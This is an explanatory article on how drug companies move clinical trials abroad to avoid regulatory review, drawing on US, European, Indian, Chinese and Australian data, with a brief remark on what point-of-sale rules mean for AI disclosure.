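# Moving Clinical Trials and Research Abroad to Avoid Oversight, and What It Means for AI Disclosure Rules

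## What does it mean to move research abroad to escape oversight?

Suppose a company in Boston plans to sell a drug in the United States. The drug looks safe in animals, and the company wants to give it to people for the first time. It can file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which then has 30 days to object. Or it can start the same trial in Australia, where it sends the regulator a form and a fee, and an ethics committee reviews the trial.

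Drug companies have faced choices of this kind for decades. *Offshoring* means moving an activity to another country, whatever the motive. *Regulatory arbitrage* is the narrower practice of placing an activity under lighter rules to avoid stricter ones, while keeping the benefits of the more strictly regulated market. The Boston company might be doing that, or it might have found a good clinic in Melbourne. To tell the two apart, we need to know something about what the rules require at each stage.

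### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

From 1938 to 1962, the United States required drug manufacturers to give the regulator information before selling a new drug (pre-market disclosure), but nobody had to tell the FDA about tests on people. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* (Nightingale, 1981) recounts how Congress introduced the 1938 rule, which required evidence that a new drug was safe, after a disaster with a medicine called elixir of sulfanilamide. Congress extended the law to human testing only after thousands of doctors had prescribed thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, under the guise of research. From 1962, manufacturers had to file before testing a drug on people and prove that it worked.

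Today a drug usually starts as one of many compounds that a company screens in laboratory animals, which doesn't require an Investigational New Drug application (IND). The company files an IND when it wants to test the drug in humans. The sponsor, who starts the trial and is responsible for it, submits the animal test results, a description of how it makes the drug, whatever it knows about earlier human use, and a protocol (the written plan of the trial). *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (the eCFR), lists these requirements.

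An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect without FDA approval 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the trial. At the first stage, FDA reviewers look mostly at safety. The examples of safety problems in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include an impurity that could harm people and a plan to dose everyone at the same time with a product that might set off an unpredictable acute reaction.

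Human testing then runs through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 generally enrolls 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to identify side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug helps patients with the disease, usually in no more than several hundred of them. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and supplies much of the evidence for the marketing application. The application contains full reports of the animal and human studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label, and the company may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Most drugs never get that far. Nightingale put the share that stop before Phase 3 at about 90 percent, but that figure dates from 1981.

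Very little of the early part is public. The FDA receives a thick file, but under its own regulations it will not reveal even the existence of an IND unless somebody has already made it public. The ethics committee sees the protocol, and participants get the explanation they need in order to consent. For everyone else there is ClinicalTrials.gov, a federal database in which sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. That duty has a hole at exactly the stage where companies are most tempted to leave: the registration rule in the eCFR covers controlled drug trials "other than a phase 1 clinical investigation". A company can give a new drug to its first American volunteers with the regulator well informed and the public, as far as this rule goes, none the wiser. (Safety reports and annual reports keep going to the FDA while the trials run.)

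### Good clinical practice and ethics review

A trial moved out of the United States is still subject to rules. Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for running trials, meant to protect participants and produce results that others can check. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, first adopted the guideline in 1996. The current text, in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), states that the common standard is meant to help regulators accept each other's trial data, so GCP exists partly to let trials cross borders.

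GCP requires an independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, to approve a trial before anyone enrols. The committee reads the protocol, the consent forms, the recruitment advertisements and the plans for paying participants. The guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one with no tie to the institution running the trial. Members who depend on the sponsor or the investigator cannot vote. The committee continues to review the trial after it starts, at intervals that depend on the risk.

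GCP leaves national law to decide whether a government agency must study the data before the first dose, and the Boston company's two options differ on this point. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) requires GCP and ethics approval for trials that start by notification, but it reviews no data when it receives the notice. By going there, the company avoids the FDA's advance review but keeps the ethics committee, the consent forms and the record-keeping.

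That avoids less oversight than the phrase "avoiding oversight" suggests, though perhaps not a trivial amount. An ethics committee may not have a toxicologist who can spot a bad impurity profile.

### Place, money and market

A rule applies to a person or company only if some fact brings them under it. Lawyers call this fact a jurisdictional hook. The three that matter for research are where the work happens, who pays for it, and where the product is sold.

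In practice, whether a trial needs an investigational new drug application (IND) depends on where it takes place. The Danish Medicines Agency, in *Clinical trials under US legislation*, tells sponsors that they may run a trial outside the United States without an IND, or run one multinational trial with its American sites under the IND and its foreign sites outside it. Exporting a drug made in the United States has its own conditions. But Australia is on a short list of countries to which a company may send an investigational drug without an IND, provided that the shipment meets the export law and Australia's own rules.

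Other rules are conditions of funding. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, has its own policy on trial registration. NIH's *Policy and Regulation on ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting* treats that policy and the federal regulation as separate sources of duty with a common aim. A funder's conditions bind a university with a federal grant but not a company that pays for its own research. The university can't escape them just by moving the work overseas if the funder has written them to follow the grant. To avoid a rule that applies only through funding, a researcher has to find another funder.

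Some rules apply only when research meets more than one condition. The US health department (HHS) notes in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) that existing federal policy calls for a single ethics board, instead of one at each site, for most research that is both federally funded and based in the United States. The requirement may no longer apply if the research moves abroad or loses its federal funding.

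The duty to get a marketing application approved is a market rule. It applies to anyone who wants to sell a new drug to Americans, wherever the trials took place. It also gives the FDA some influence over foreign trials it never authorised, because the agency can refuse results that don't meet good clinical practice (GCP) standards or that it can't check.

A firm that moves its trial abroad escapes the rules that depend on where the trial is run, but it still faces the rules that depend on where the drug is sold unless it also gives up that market. For a drug company, the American market is usually a major reason to develop the drug. The Boston company has delayed dealing with the FDA, but the delay may be short, because running Phase 2 in the United States would require an IND that includes the Australian results.

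### Offshoring, arbitrage and two other ways out

HHS calls the movement of early trials out of the United States "offshoring," but the word should not imply a motive. HHS says the FDA's 30-day review is comparable to the equivalent steps in China and Australia, but that ethics approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can then add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. Some of that delay comes from regulation, since federal rules require the ethics review. But a company that moves a trial abroad to avoid a hospital's slow contract negotiations isn't escaping oversight in the ordinary sense.

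A rough test is whether the firm would still have moved if both countries had the same rules. If so, the move is only offshoring. If lighter rules tipped the decision, or were one of several reasons for it, the move is also arbitrage, as long as the firm still wants customers in the stricter country. An Australian company that tests in Australia and sells only to Australians, for example, is not engaged in arbitrage. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the firm would have done under identical rules, and companies have little reason to disclose that they left to avoid demanding reviews.

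A firm that dislikes a rule can also abandon the work instead of moving it abroad. Either choice reduces the number of domestic trials, so telling them apart requires data on foreign trials. Anyone who counts only domestic trials may mistake abandoned projects for relocated ones. Relocated work still happens, with whatever risks it carries, under another country's oversight, whereas abandoning a project removes both its risks and its possible benefits.

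A firm can also continue its research and keep the results private. Market rules apply only when a product is sold, so they don't cover work that never leads to a sale. Drug companies gain little from this because a secret drug earns nothing. They can also do it only for laboratory and animal work, since the 1962 law added a second checkpoint at the first human test. Secrecy would be much more attractive in an industry where a product is useful to its maker before any customer sees it.

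### When moving pays

The choice between staying and moving comes down to one comparison. A firm moves when

**S > M + p × L**

where *S* is the value of the time and compliance cost it saves, *M* is the cost of moving, *p* is the probability that the home regulator rejects the results, and *L* is the loss if that happens. Strictly, *p* should be the *extra* probability of rejection that comes from having gone abroad, since regulators turn down plenty of home-grown results as well.

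In an example with invented numbers, moving saves the company $20 million but costs $5 million for a local sponsor, new contracts and staff travel. If the FDA refuses the data, the company loses $100 million. At a 20% chance of rejection, the expected cost of moving is 5 + 20 = $25 million, which is more than the saving, so the company stays. At 10%, the expected cost is 5 + 10 = $15 million, so the company moves. The expected cost equals the saving when the chance of rejection is (20 − 5) / 100, or 15%.

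Australia is the same in both cases. If a home regulator can raise the perceived chance of rejection from 10% to 20%, for instance by inspecting foreign sites, it keeps the trial at home without any power abroad. It can also reduce the advantage of leaving by making the home route faster. According to HHS, the FDA believes that sponsors could save up to 6 to 12 months if they submitted only what a Phase 1 trial needs. If a faster home route cut the advantage of leaving from 20 million to 12 million (also invented figures), the tipping point would drop from 15% to 7%.

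The formula treats the firm as indifferent to risk, which a small company with a single drug probably isn't. Such a company might stay at home even if the chance of ruin abroad were only 10%. The formula also leaves out the option of dropping the project. Suppose the project is worth only 15 million before compliance costs, the home rules cost 20 million, and the foreign rules cost nothing. At home the company loses 5 million. Abroad, with a 20% chance of rejection, it expects to lose 10 million, so it drops the project. If the chance of rejection is 5%, it expects to gain 5 million abroad, so it moves. Whether the strict home rule ends the research or sends it abroad therefore depends on the chance of rejection.

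The decision to move depends heavily on *L*, the loss from rejection, which varies by phase. If the FDA rejects a Phase 3 trial, the company loses years of work on thousands of patients, whereas after a Phase 1 rejection it may only have to repeat a study of a few dozen people. If the loss is 10 million instead of 100 million, the company moves even if it is *certain* of rejection, because 5 + 10 is still less than 20. Such a move is plausible because, as HHS points out, sponsors abroad may already be generating human data that can attract investment while their American rivals wait for FDA feedback. The threat of rejection should therefore deter companies from moving late trials much more than early ones.

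When *L* is zero, a firm never needs the home regulator to accept anything, so it will move whenever the saving exceeds the cost of the move, however strict that regulator is about evidence. This case is relevant to AI because a company can train a model and use it internally before any sale, so a rule that applies only at the point of sale may take effect late or not at all. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that competition to lead the technology will force governments and companies to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which rules differ between countries.

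## How much drug testing moved abroad?

Nobody counts the trials that moved from one country to another. Regulators, researchers and data companies instead count new compounds, patients in approved applications, registry entries, or trials that begin in a given year. Nearly all of these counts show where testing takes place, but only a few, including the oldest, can show that it used to take place somewhere else.

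### The first test goes abroad, 1963 to 1975

In the 1970s a University of Rochester group collected data from almost every drug company working in the United States on the new compounds it had given to people. Lasagna, Wardell and colleagues (1978), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation*, counted 1,103 such compounds between 1963 and 1975, 859 of them from 36 American-owned firms and the rest from 10 foreign-owned firms.

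In 1973, American firms ran the first human tests of 34% of their compounds abroad. For the four largest firms, the share was 50%. Some industry research directors expected the flow abroad to slow as foreign costs and rules caught up with American ones, but it was still growing in 1975, the last year of data. Compounds that companies brought back to the United States for further study were also taking longer to return.

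This is good evidence that testing moved abroad, because the study followed the same American firms over time. From 1966 on, they began testing a fairly constant number of compounds in people each year, so a rise in the number starting abroad meant a fall in the number starting at home. But only the first test moved. IND filings also stayed fairly flat, which suggests that companies still brought their compounds to the FDA, only later.

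Under this narrow measure, a compound counts as foreign if its first volunteers were abroad, regardless of how many there were or where later trials took place. The measure also misses research that stopped. The number of compounds that American firms tested in people appeared to drop sharply in the mid-1960s, just after the 1962 law, though Lasagna's group would not attribute the drop to the law without data from before 1963. If the law was the cause, some of the missing compounds may not have been tested in people in any country.

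### Patients in the regulators' files, 2005 to 2011

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, examined where the evidence came from for the drugs and biologics (vaccines and other products made from living material) that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Its report, *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), found that 129 applications contained trial data. The FDA couldn't find eight of them, so the percentages are based on the other 121.

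Of those 121 applications, 97 (80%) included at least one foreign trial site. That count would include an application with one foreign site and two hundred American ones. Only 10 applications (8%) relied on foreign data alone.

Foreign sites made up 54% of all trial sites and enrolled 78% of all subjects. A single trial in Sweden raised the second figure by enrolling almost 83,000 people, more than a quarter of all subjects. The foreign share of subjects was about 69% without that trial, and 57% for drugs alone. Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites, so most were not in poor countries. Central and South America had only 7% of foreign sites but 26% of foreign subjects, so clinics there enrolled far more people on average.

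These figures leave out drugs that failed and probably understate early testing abroad. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that the FDA may not know about some early trials, because sponsors were increasingly running them abroad without INDs.

The European Medicines Agency (2013) did a similar analysis of pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, in 677 applications submitted from 2005 to 2011. After excluding five giant trials, it found that 61.9% of roughly 898,000 patients came from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland. But almost half of the patients from outside this area were in the United States.

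The share from outside both Europe and North America rose from 20% in 2005 to 37% in 2011. Over the same years the American share fell from 39% to 28%, while the number of American patients *rose*, from 33,640 to 39,909. The agency simply had more applications to count, 108 in 2011 against 44 in 2005. (The figures also lag: most patients had entered their trials one to five years before the company applied.)

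### China's share, on several counts

China supplied 0.9% of the patients in those European files. The largest shift in where drugs are tested since the Rochester study came next, though estimates of its size vary considerably by source.

Barwick, Xia and Xia (2026), in *From Free Rider to Innovator*, found that China had under 8% of the world's trials in 2010 and passed the United States in annual registrations by 2020. Bollyky (2026), in the congressional testimony *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, reported a steeper rise, from 1% of trial starts in 2009 to roughly 30% in 2024. HHS reports that China registered over 7,100 trials in 2024, or 39% of the global total, while KrASIA's *China leads in global clinical trials* gives the same 7,100 trials as a 30% share. Since 7,100 is 39% of about 18,200 and 30% of about 23,700, the two sources differ on how many trials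 the rest of the world ran.

Some of the spread comes from the difference between registering a trial and starting one. A registered trial can start in a different year from its registration, or never start. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Registered Clinical Trial Trends in East Asia and the United States*, found that between 15% and 35% of randomised trials in 2023, depending on the country, did not meet the study's test for on-time registration.

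The choice of registry matters even more. Lee and colleagues counted 16,612 Chinese trials in 2023 against 9,100 American ones, using the World Health Organization's platform, which pools national registries and covers more than drug trials. China's drug regulator keeps a much smaller list of trials meant to support drug registration. Covington's *China's Drug Regulator Releases Report on Clinical Trial Progress in China* (2025) reports 4,900 new entries in 2024, and Wu's *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* (2026) reports 5,215 in 2025. A count from the American database alone would understate the number of trials abroad. Registration there is mandatory for trials in the United States and for treatments whose makers seek FDA approval, but voluntary for other foreign trials, according to Our World in Data's *Number of clinical trials by status*.

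Nedog (2024), in *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe*, presented figures that the data company IQVIA compiled for the European drug industry's trade association. China had 29% of all trial starts in 2023, or about 6,400 trials, but companies sponsored only 1,412 of them. The rest had non-commercial sponsors such as hospitals and universities. The United States still led in company-sponsored trials, with 1,719.

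Trials that run in several countries are also hard to count. Our World in Data's *Number of clinical trials* assigns each trial to the country with the most sites, so a trial with thirty sites in the United States, twenty in Poland and ten in China counts as American. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts "country uses", so it would count the same trial once for each of the three countries. This second method makes Europe look larger and China smaller, because Chinese trials rarely cross a border. Only 1.8% of China's randomised trials did so in 2023, compared with 13.1% of American ones. Western Europe had 27% of the world's country uses in 2025, though this was still a 17% drop from 2019.

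The comparison also depends on the trial phase. According to HHS, China overtook the United States in Phase 1 trials in 2021 and in trials of all kinds in 2024. A physician at China's National Cancer Center, whom Wu cites, said China took the lead in Phase 1 trials in 2025. GlobalData, another data company, still had the United States slightly ahead in trials of innovative drugs in 2024.

| What the count covers | Year | China | United States |
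|---|---|---|---|
| All trials on the WHO platform (Lee and colleagues) | 2023 | 16,612 | 9,100 |
| Registered trials (HHS) | 2024 | over 7,100 (39% of world) | fewer than China |
| Company trial starts, Phases 1 to 4 (Nedog) | 2023 | 1,412 | 1,719 |
| Innovative drug trials (GlobalData) | 2024 | 30% of world | 33% of world |
| Chinese drug regulator's registry (Covington) | 2024 | 4,900 | not applicable |

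For claims about companies moving drug trials, the company row is the most useful and the WHO row is nearly useless.

The latest figures are mixed. The IQVIA Institute counted more trial starts in 2025 among sponsors with headquarters in the United States and fewer among Chinese and European ones, although registrations with China's regulator grew by 6.4%. China had a third of the Phase 1 to 3 trials that began in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Clinical Trials Day 2026* (Kartal Allen, 2026). Its starts were up 6.5% on a year earlier, compared with 12% for American starts and 9.8% for European ones. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but these figures don't suggest a large move abroad.

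### Why a falling share is weak evidence of relocation

A country's share of the world's trials can fall even if no trials move abroad. Suppose a country starts 100 of the world's 500 trials, or 20%. Ten years later it still starts 100, but the rest of the world has gone from 400 to 900, so the country's share has fallen to 10%.

If the world total instead stays at 500 and sponsors move 50 of the country's trials abroad, the country's share is 50 out of 500, again 10%. If the sponsors drop those 50 trials altogether, the share is 50 out of 450, or 11%. It is hard to tell from the share alone which of the three cases occurred.

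Europe's share of new clinical trials fell because the world total grew, while the number started in Europe barely changed. According to Nedog's figures, the European Economic Area started 2,424 of the world's 13,255 new trials in 2013 (18%) and 2,449 of 23,888 in 2022 (10%).

In 2023 the number also dropped, to 1,978, and the share fell to 9%. Part of the drop reflected a worldwide decline after the pandemic, but the decline was faster in Europe. Company trials in Germany fell from 618 in 2018 to 417 in 2023, while Spain's total barely changed. Trials with at least one site in the Area enrolled about 60,000 fewer patients in 2023 than in 2018, while global enrolment in company trials grew by 12%. Some research in Europe therefore shrank, but these totals don't show whether sponsors moved it or gave it up. Europe held up better in company trials that span several countries. Its share of those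 fell from 25% in 2013 to 19% in 2023, according to EFPIA's *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe*, the full version of the same study.

The company figures give a rough upper limit on how many trials moved from the United States to China. Between 2018 and 2023, American starts fell by 131 and Chinese starts rose by 685. Even if all 131 lost trials had gone to China, they would explain less than a fifth of the increase there. The true number of departures could be higher, because 131 is a net figure and new American trials may have replaced some of those that left.

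A better method is to look at who sponsors the new trials, since a Chinese company testing its own drug in China hasn't moved anything abroad. *How China became a global pharmaceutical powerhouse* (Barwick et al., VoxDev, 2026) reports that domestic firms accounted for 88% of the increase in China's private-sector trials after 2015, while multinational companies' pipelines there stayed roughly flat. *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a brief on the same research from Stanford's SCCEI, concludes that the growth did not come from multinationals relocating their research. Pharmaceutical Technology's *China surpasses US for annual trials* reports that most ongoing trials in China take place only there, and that Chinese sponsors run over 70% of those.

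Sponsor counts, however, don't capture cases where companies buy foreign drugs instead of doing the research themselves. An American company can buy a drug that a Chinese firm has already tested in people, and so get early human data from China without moving a trial. HHS puts the licensing of Chinese drugs by global companies at over $137 billion in 2025. Some of those purchases presumably replaced research that the buyers would otherwise have done at home.

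Still, American drug development hasn't shrunk overall. Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) describes a count of early-stage programmes, each one drug for one disease, grouped by the headquarters of the firm that originated it. The American share fell from about 48% in 2015 to just over 37% in 2024, but the world total rose from 10,417 to 18,999, so the number of American programmes grew from about 5,000 to about 7,000. The count doesn't show where those firms test their drugs, since a Boston company's compound counts as American even if its first volunteers are in Melbourne.

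Australia is the place to look for that kind of move, because the Boston company in the earlier example could start its trial there by notification. According to Nedog, companies started 436 trials in Australia in 2018 and 444 in 2023, so the total barely changed. But that count combines all four phases, so a gain of forty first-in-human trials from American start-ups would not show up if Australia had also lost forty late-stage trials.

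## Did lighter oversight cause the move, or did cost, patients and markets?

The Rochester figures show American companies sending their first human tests abroad, but not why. Lighter rules are only one possible reason. *Representation from India in multinational, interventional, phase 2 or 3 trials* lists the usual explanations: lower costs, tougher regulation in the United States, patients who have never taken a drug for their disease, faster enrolment, and a plan to sell the drug in the new country later. A company could have all five reasons at once.

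Researchers can separate the effect of oversight from the other causes by studying times when a government changed its rules while wages, hospitals and the supply of patients stayed roughly the same. Economists call this a natural experiment. If trials leave soon after the rules tighten, and leave faster than they do elsewhere, the rules probably contributed. The available cases are hard to interpret because governments usually rewrite trial rules in response to a scandal or a struggling industry, and either could change the number of trials on its own.

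### The United States after 1962

The duty to file an IND, which began in 1963, does not seem to have been enough to drive companies' first human tests abroad. Lasagna and colleagues found that from 1963 to 1969 American firms ran an average of only 8% of these tests abroad. The share rose to 34% in 1973, fell to 31% in 1974, and stood at 47% in the incomplete data for 1975.

A lag of that length doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the burden kept growing after Congress passed the law. A successful compound took 31 months to get from its IND to approval in 1966 and 71 months in 1969, just before the move abroad gathered pace. But most of the added time came in the final review of the marketing application, which went from 14 months to 43, and a company can't avoid that review by giving the first dose in London. The testing stage, which it can partly avoid, went from 17 months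 to 28.

Spending followed a similar pattern. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* reported that the foreign share of the American industry's research budget rose from 5.0% in 1961 to 15.4% in 1974, with most of the increase after 1971. Domestic research spending also roughly doubled over those years after inflation, although it barely grew after 1971.

Other countries were also becoming better places to do research. Between 1969 and 1972, drug research spending grew by 14% to 25% a year in West Germany, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Japan and France, compared with 4% to 8% in the United States. Foreign customers were becoming more important too. From 1972 to 1973, foreign sales at fifteen large American firms grew by 30%, while domestic sales grew by 10%. A company with growing sales and good scientists in Britain had reasons to test drugs there whatever the FDA did.

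Critics of the FDA also pointed to an American law that prohibited companies from exporting drugs the agency had not approved for sale. A firm with permission to sell a drug in Britain but not at home had to make it outside the United States. The foreword to Grabowski's book repeats the charge that the FDA "forced" firms to manufacture abroad. Grabowski himself thought the ban gave companies an extra reason to build foreign plants, though they had started building them before 1962, and multinationals in many industries did the same to avoid tariffs or keep up with local rivals.

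The ban explains the move of factories better than the move of trials, because it let companies ship an unapproved drug to a qualified expert for research. The FDA's distrust of foreign trial data also gave firms a reason to keep testing at home. Grabowski did find that drug companies were the only American multinationals that habitually launched new products abroad first, and he tied this closely to the difference in rules.

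Lasagna's group believed that regulation had reduced drug innovation but admitted they could not measure by how much, because they couldn't separate its effect from other influences on the industry. The same problem applies to the move abroad. Regulation was probably one cause, but the timing suggests that delays that built up over years mattered more than the 1962 law as Congress passed it.

### One European directive, six results

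A change in European Union law came closer to a proper experiment. From May 2004 at the latest, the Clinical Trials Directive required every member state to authorise drug trials under common standards. This clearly tightened the rules in some countries. Germany had let sponsors start trials after notifying the authorities, but now required authorisation. Britain had required neither approval nor notification for trials on healthy volunteers. In Italy and Spain, however, the directive made approval quicker.

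Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, collected the applications that sponsors sent to six national regulators from 2001 to 2009. He compared the average number of applications per year in the three years before and the three years after each country changed its law.

| Country | Company applications a year, before and after | Academic applications a year, before and after |
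|---|---|---|
| Britain (without Phase 1) | 656 → 576 | 592 → 256 |
| France | 885 → 727 | 310 → 247 |
| Germany | about 1,300 → 1,170 | about 200 → 259 |
| Netherlands | 405 → 351 | 292 → 246 |
| Spain | 446 → 556 | 130 → 104 |
| Italy | 433 → 479 | 153 → 260 |

Total applications fell in Germany and Britain, where the directive added a step, and rose in Italy and Spain, where it removed some waiting. This is roughly what one would expect if rules matter. But Italy's government also subsidised its growth. From 2003 it waived fees for academic sponsors, helped with the cost of trial drugs and put a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to fund independent research.

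The largest change in the table is the 57% fall in applications from British academics. Company applications in Britain fell by 12% on the same comparison, but their trend over the whole nine years was almost flat, at −0.4% a year. Numbers could have dropped around 2004 and then partly recovered. The directive cannot explain all of the academic decline. Health officials were already worried about a decline that had begun in 2003, and researchers were struggling with a reorganised system of ethics committees and with hospital trusts that each wanted their own approval. In Germany, the new law brought previously exempt studies into the count, which could hide part of a fall.

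The best-known figure for the damage comes from CMAJ (2012), the Canadian medical journal, which reported that applications across the European Union fell 24%, from 5,028 in 2007 to 3,800 in 2011, as companies left for countries with friendlier rules. It also attributed an average delay of 152 days to the directive. Starting the comparison in 2007 makes this argument look stronger. According to Hartmann, the European total was 3,969 in 2005, so it rose by more than a quarter in the first years under the new rules, and in 2011 it was only 4% below its 2005 level.

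*Development in the number of clinical trial applications in Western Europe*, a later study of ten countries by Dombernowsky, Hædersdal and colleagues, found a slower decline of 3.9% a year from 2007 to 2011, mostly in company trials. Applications then levelled off and rose by 10% in 2015, while the directive was still in force. Dombernowsky and colleagues named the directive, national politics and a worldwide shift in trials as possible causes, without choosing between them. For Germany, *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* reports that statistics from the two national drug agencies don't really support a fall of a quarter.

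Hartmann put the growth of trials in the United States at about 7% a year over the decade, faster than in Italy, which would be odd if companies had mainly been looking for weak regulators. Trials in South Korea and China grew by 30% or more, from a low base, after both countries had adopted international trial standards. Companies may not go to a country until it has enough regulation to make its data usable.

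Switching to new rules can also cause a sudden drop in applications. German sponsors rushed to notify trials under the old rules in the spring and summer of 2004, which left fewer applications for the following months. Italy had a similar dip two decades later, when the EU replaced the directive with a new regulation. *A decade of clinical trials in Italy (2016–2025)* records 688 applications in 2023, when sponsors had to switch to the new online system, and 838 in 2025. Data ending in 2023 might have been misread as a sign that trials were leaving Italy.

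### India loosens, tightens and loosens again

India has both loosened and tightened its trial rules, so its experience helps test whether oversight affects where trials are run. Until 2005, a foreign company could run a Phase 2 trial there only after completing Phase 3 abroad. The government then dropped this "phase lag", sped up approvals and opened public hospitals to trials. According to *Did relaxing clinical trial regulation enhance the stock of scientific knowledge*, Phase 3 trials with no earlier Indian Phase 2 trial increased at first, especially among Western sponsors. This is good evidence that the phase lag restriction had been keeping trials of this kind out of India.

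The Indian case is weaker evidence that lax oversight attracted trials. Porter (2018) points out in *Regulating clinical trials in India* that the same reforms made ethics committee approval compulsory and tied it to good clinical practice, partly so that foreign regulators would accept the results. India also began granting drug patents in 2005, so companies had less reason to fear that someone would copy a compound they were testing.

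In 2013 the rules tightened abruptly, after reports of patients harmed or enrolled without proper consent. The Supreme Court halted new trials until the government set up better monitoring. Applications then had to pass three committees, and sponsors had to record the consent discussion on video. New compensation rules went further than the international guidelines. A sponsor could owe money because a patient had received a placebo, or because the experimental drug had failed to work.

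Applications fell from 480 in 2012 to 207 in 2013, and approvals fell from 253 to 73, according to government data in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical research*. If the regulator had kept approving 53% of applications, as it did in 2012, it would have approved about 109 in 2013. So around 144 of the 180 lost approvals came from sponsors submitting fewer applications, and about 36 came from the regulator approving a smaller share of them. The split is approximate because the regulator decides some applications the year after they are submitted.

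Other counts differ on both the starting point and the size of the fall. Porter cites official figures of 500 approvals in 2010 and 107 in 2013. Gaffney (2012), in *Indian Clinical Trials Sector Slowing Down*, reported 855 approved trials in 2010 and 791 in 2011. Only Porter's figures cover both 2010 and 2013, but Gaffney's show that approvals fell in 2011, two years before the court intervened. Industry representatives were already complaining then about slow approvals and poorly trained reviewers.

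Some of the trials did go elsewhere. The Pharmaceutical Journal named five Indian drug companies that had moved trials out of the country, and two contract research firms (companies that run trials for others) that had expanded into places such as Malaysia and Thailand. One of the drug companies, Biocon, was running a Phase 3 trial in Europe, which companies don't choose for light regulation. But the article listed companies and didn't count trials, and none of the Indian totals track cancelled trials to new countries. They therefore can't show how many of the missing applications became trials in places such as Malaysia and how many trials just stopped. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, suspended about 40 Indian trials.

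Sponsors seem to have minded the uncertainty at least as much as the strictness. They can budget for an ethics committee with higher standards, but an open-ended duty to compensate participants when a drug doesn't work is hard to price or insure, because drugs in trials often don't work. The government narrowed the compensation rules in December 2014, and the next year it limited the video requirement to vulnerable participants in trials of new compounds. Porter took this as a sign that the threat of departure limits what a host country can ask of sponsors. He doubted that countries would race to the bottom, though, because companies also fear scandals and having their data rejected in the United States and Europe.

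### China's growth and its insurance list

China is the case most people have in mind when they worry about trials leaving the West. In 2015 it overhauled its review of trial applications and cleared much of a large backlog, and trial numbers rose sharply in 2016 and 2017. That rise is hard to attribute to the review reform because in 2016 China also began to expand its national list of reimbursed drugs. Public insurance had mostly covered cheap generics. The government offered to cover new drugs for almost the whole population if companies cut their prices, typically by 50% to 60%. Sales volumes rose so much that revenue from a listed drug doubled on average, and for cancer drugs it rose by 500%.

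The effects of two reforms a year apart are hard to separate by date alone, so Barwick, Xia and Xia compared diseases, as they explain in their summary for VoxDev. They divided drug development into 332 disease categories and counted how many drugs in each category the insurance list had added. Faster review helped companies working on any disease, but the new insurance money went mainly to certain diseases, such as lung, liver and kidney cancer. If trials grew most in the categories with the most newly covered drugs, the insurance reform is the more likely cause.

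Trials did grow most in those categories. In categories where the list added no drugs, trial activity did not rise after 2015, although companies in those fields had the same faster reviews and supply of returning scientists. Barwick and colleagues attribute 43% of the growth in cancer trials to the insurance reform and 24% to accumulated knowledge and the movement of talent, which leaves roughly a third unexplained.

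They estimate that the 2015 review reform raised trial counts by about 8%. This is not directly comparable with the insurance reform's 43%, which is a share of the *growth* in trials. Suppose a country goes from 100 trials to 300. A reform that raises the original count by 8% adds 8 trials, while one that explains 43% of the growth adds 86. In this invented example, the insurance reform adds almost eleven times as many trials as the review reform, about twice the ratio of 43 to 8.

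This method may overstate the effect of insurance, because officials didn't pick drugs for the list at random. They may have added more drugs in fields where companies were already busy, and some of the growth would then have happened without the insurance money. Chinese trial numbers ran parallel to American ones until 2016, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation. The two reforms may also have needed each other. A bigger market gives a company a reason to run a trial, but with the old backlog it might have waited years to start. In a comparison between diseases, that joint effect would look like the effect of insurance alone, because the extra trials would appear only for diseases with new insurance money.

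Even with generous allowances for both problems, the result makes it hard to explain China's rise by lax rules. Most of the growth came from domestic firms, which were already in China and were responding to the prospect of selling drugs. Lighter review does play a part in some fields. HHS notes that for cell and gene therapies, China allows investigator-initiated trials, which a doctor or hospital starts instead of a company, with more flexibility and somewhat less oversight.

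*The changing geography of clinical research* (Haeussler and Rake, 2017) found that a country's scientific knowledge explained its level of trial activity far better than its costs did. The study used registry data from 2002 to 2012 to compare countries outside the traditional centres of drug research. Growth came more from Phase 2 trials, which depend on expertise, than from large Phase 3 trials, where cheap recruitment should matter most. India, supposedly the low-cost destination, grew only slightly. The study covers trials by local researchers as well as visiting companies, so it is better evidence of where research flourishes than of why companies move trials abroad.

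### Australia and the first dose

For that company, the comparison with Australia is more relevant. Australia's notification scheme looks like the purest case of lighter oversight, since the regulator reviews no data before the trial starts. HHS reports that a trial there can begin within 70 days of the final protocol, and that sponsors in the United States take an average of 380 days just to get from requesting a meeting with the FDA to filing an IND.

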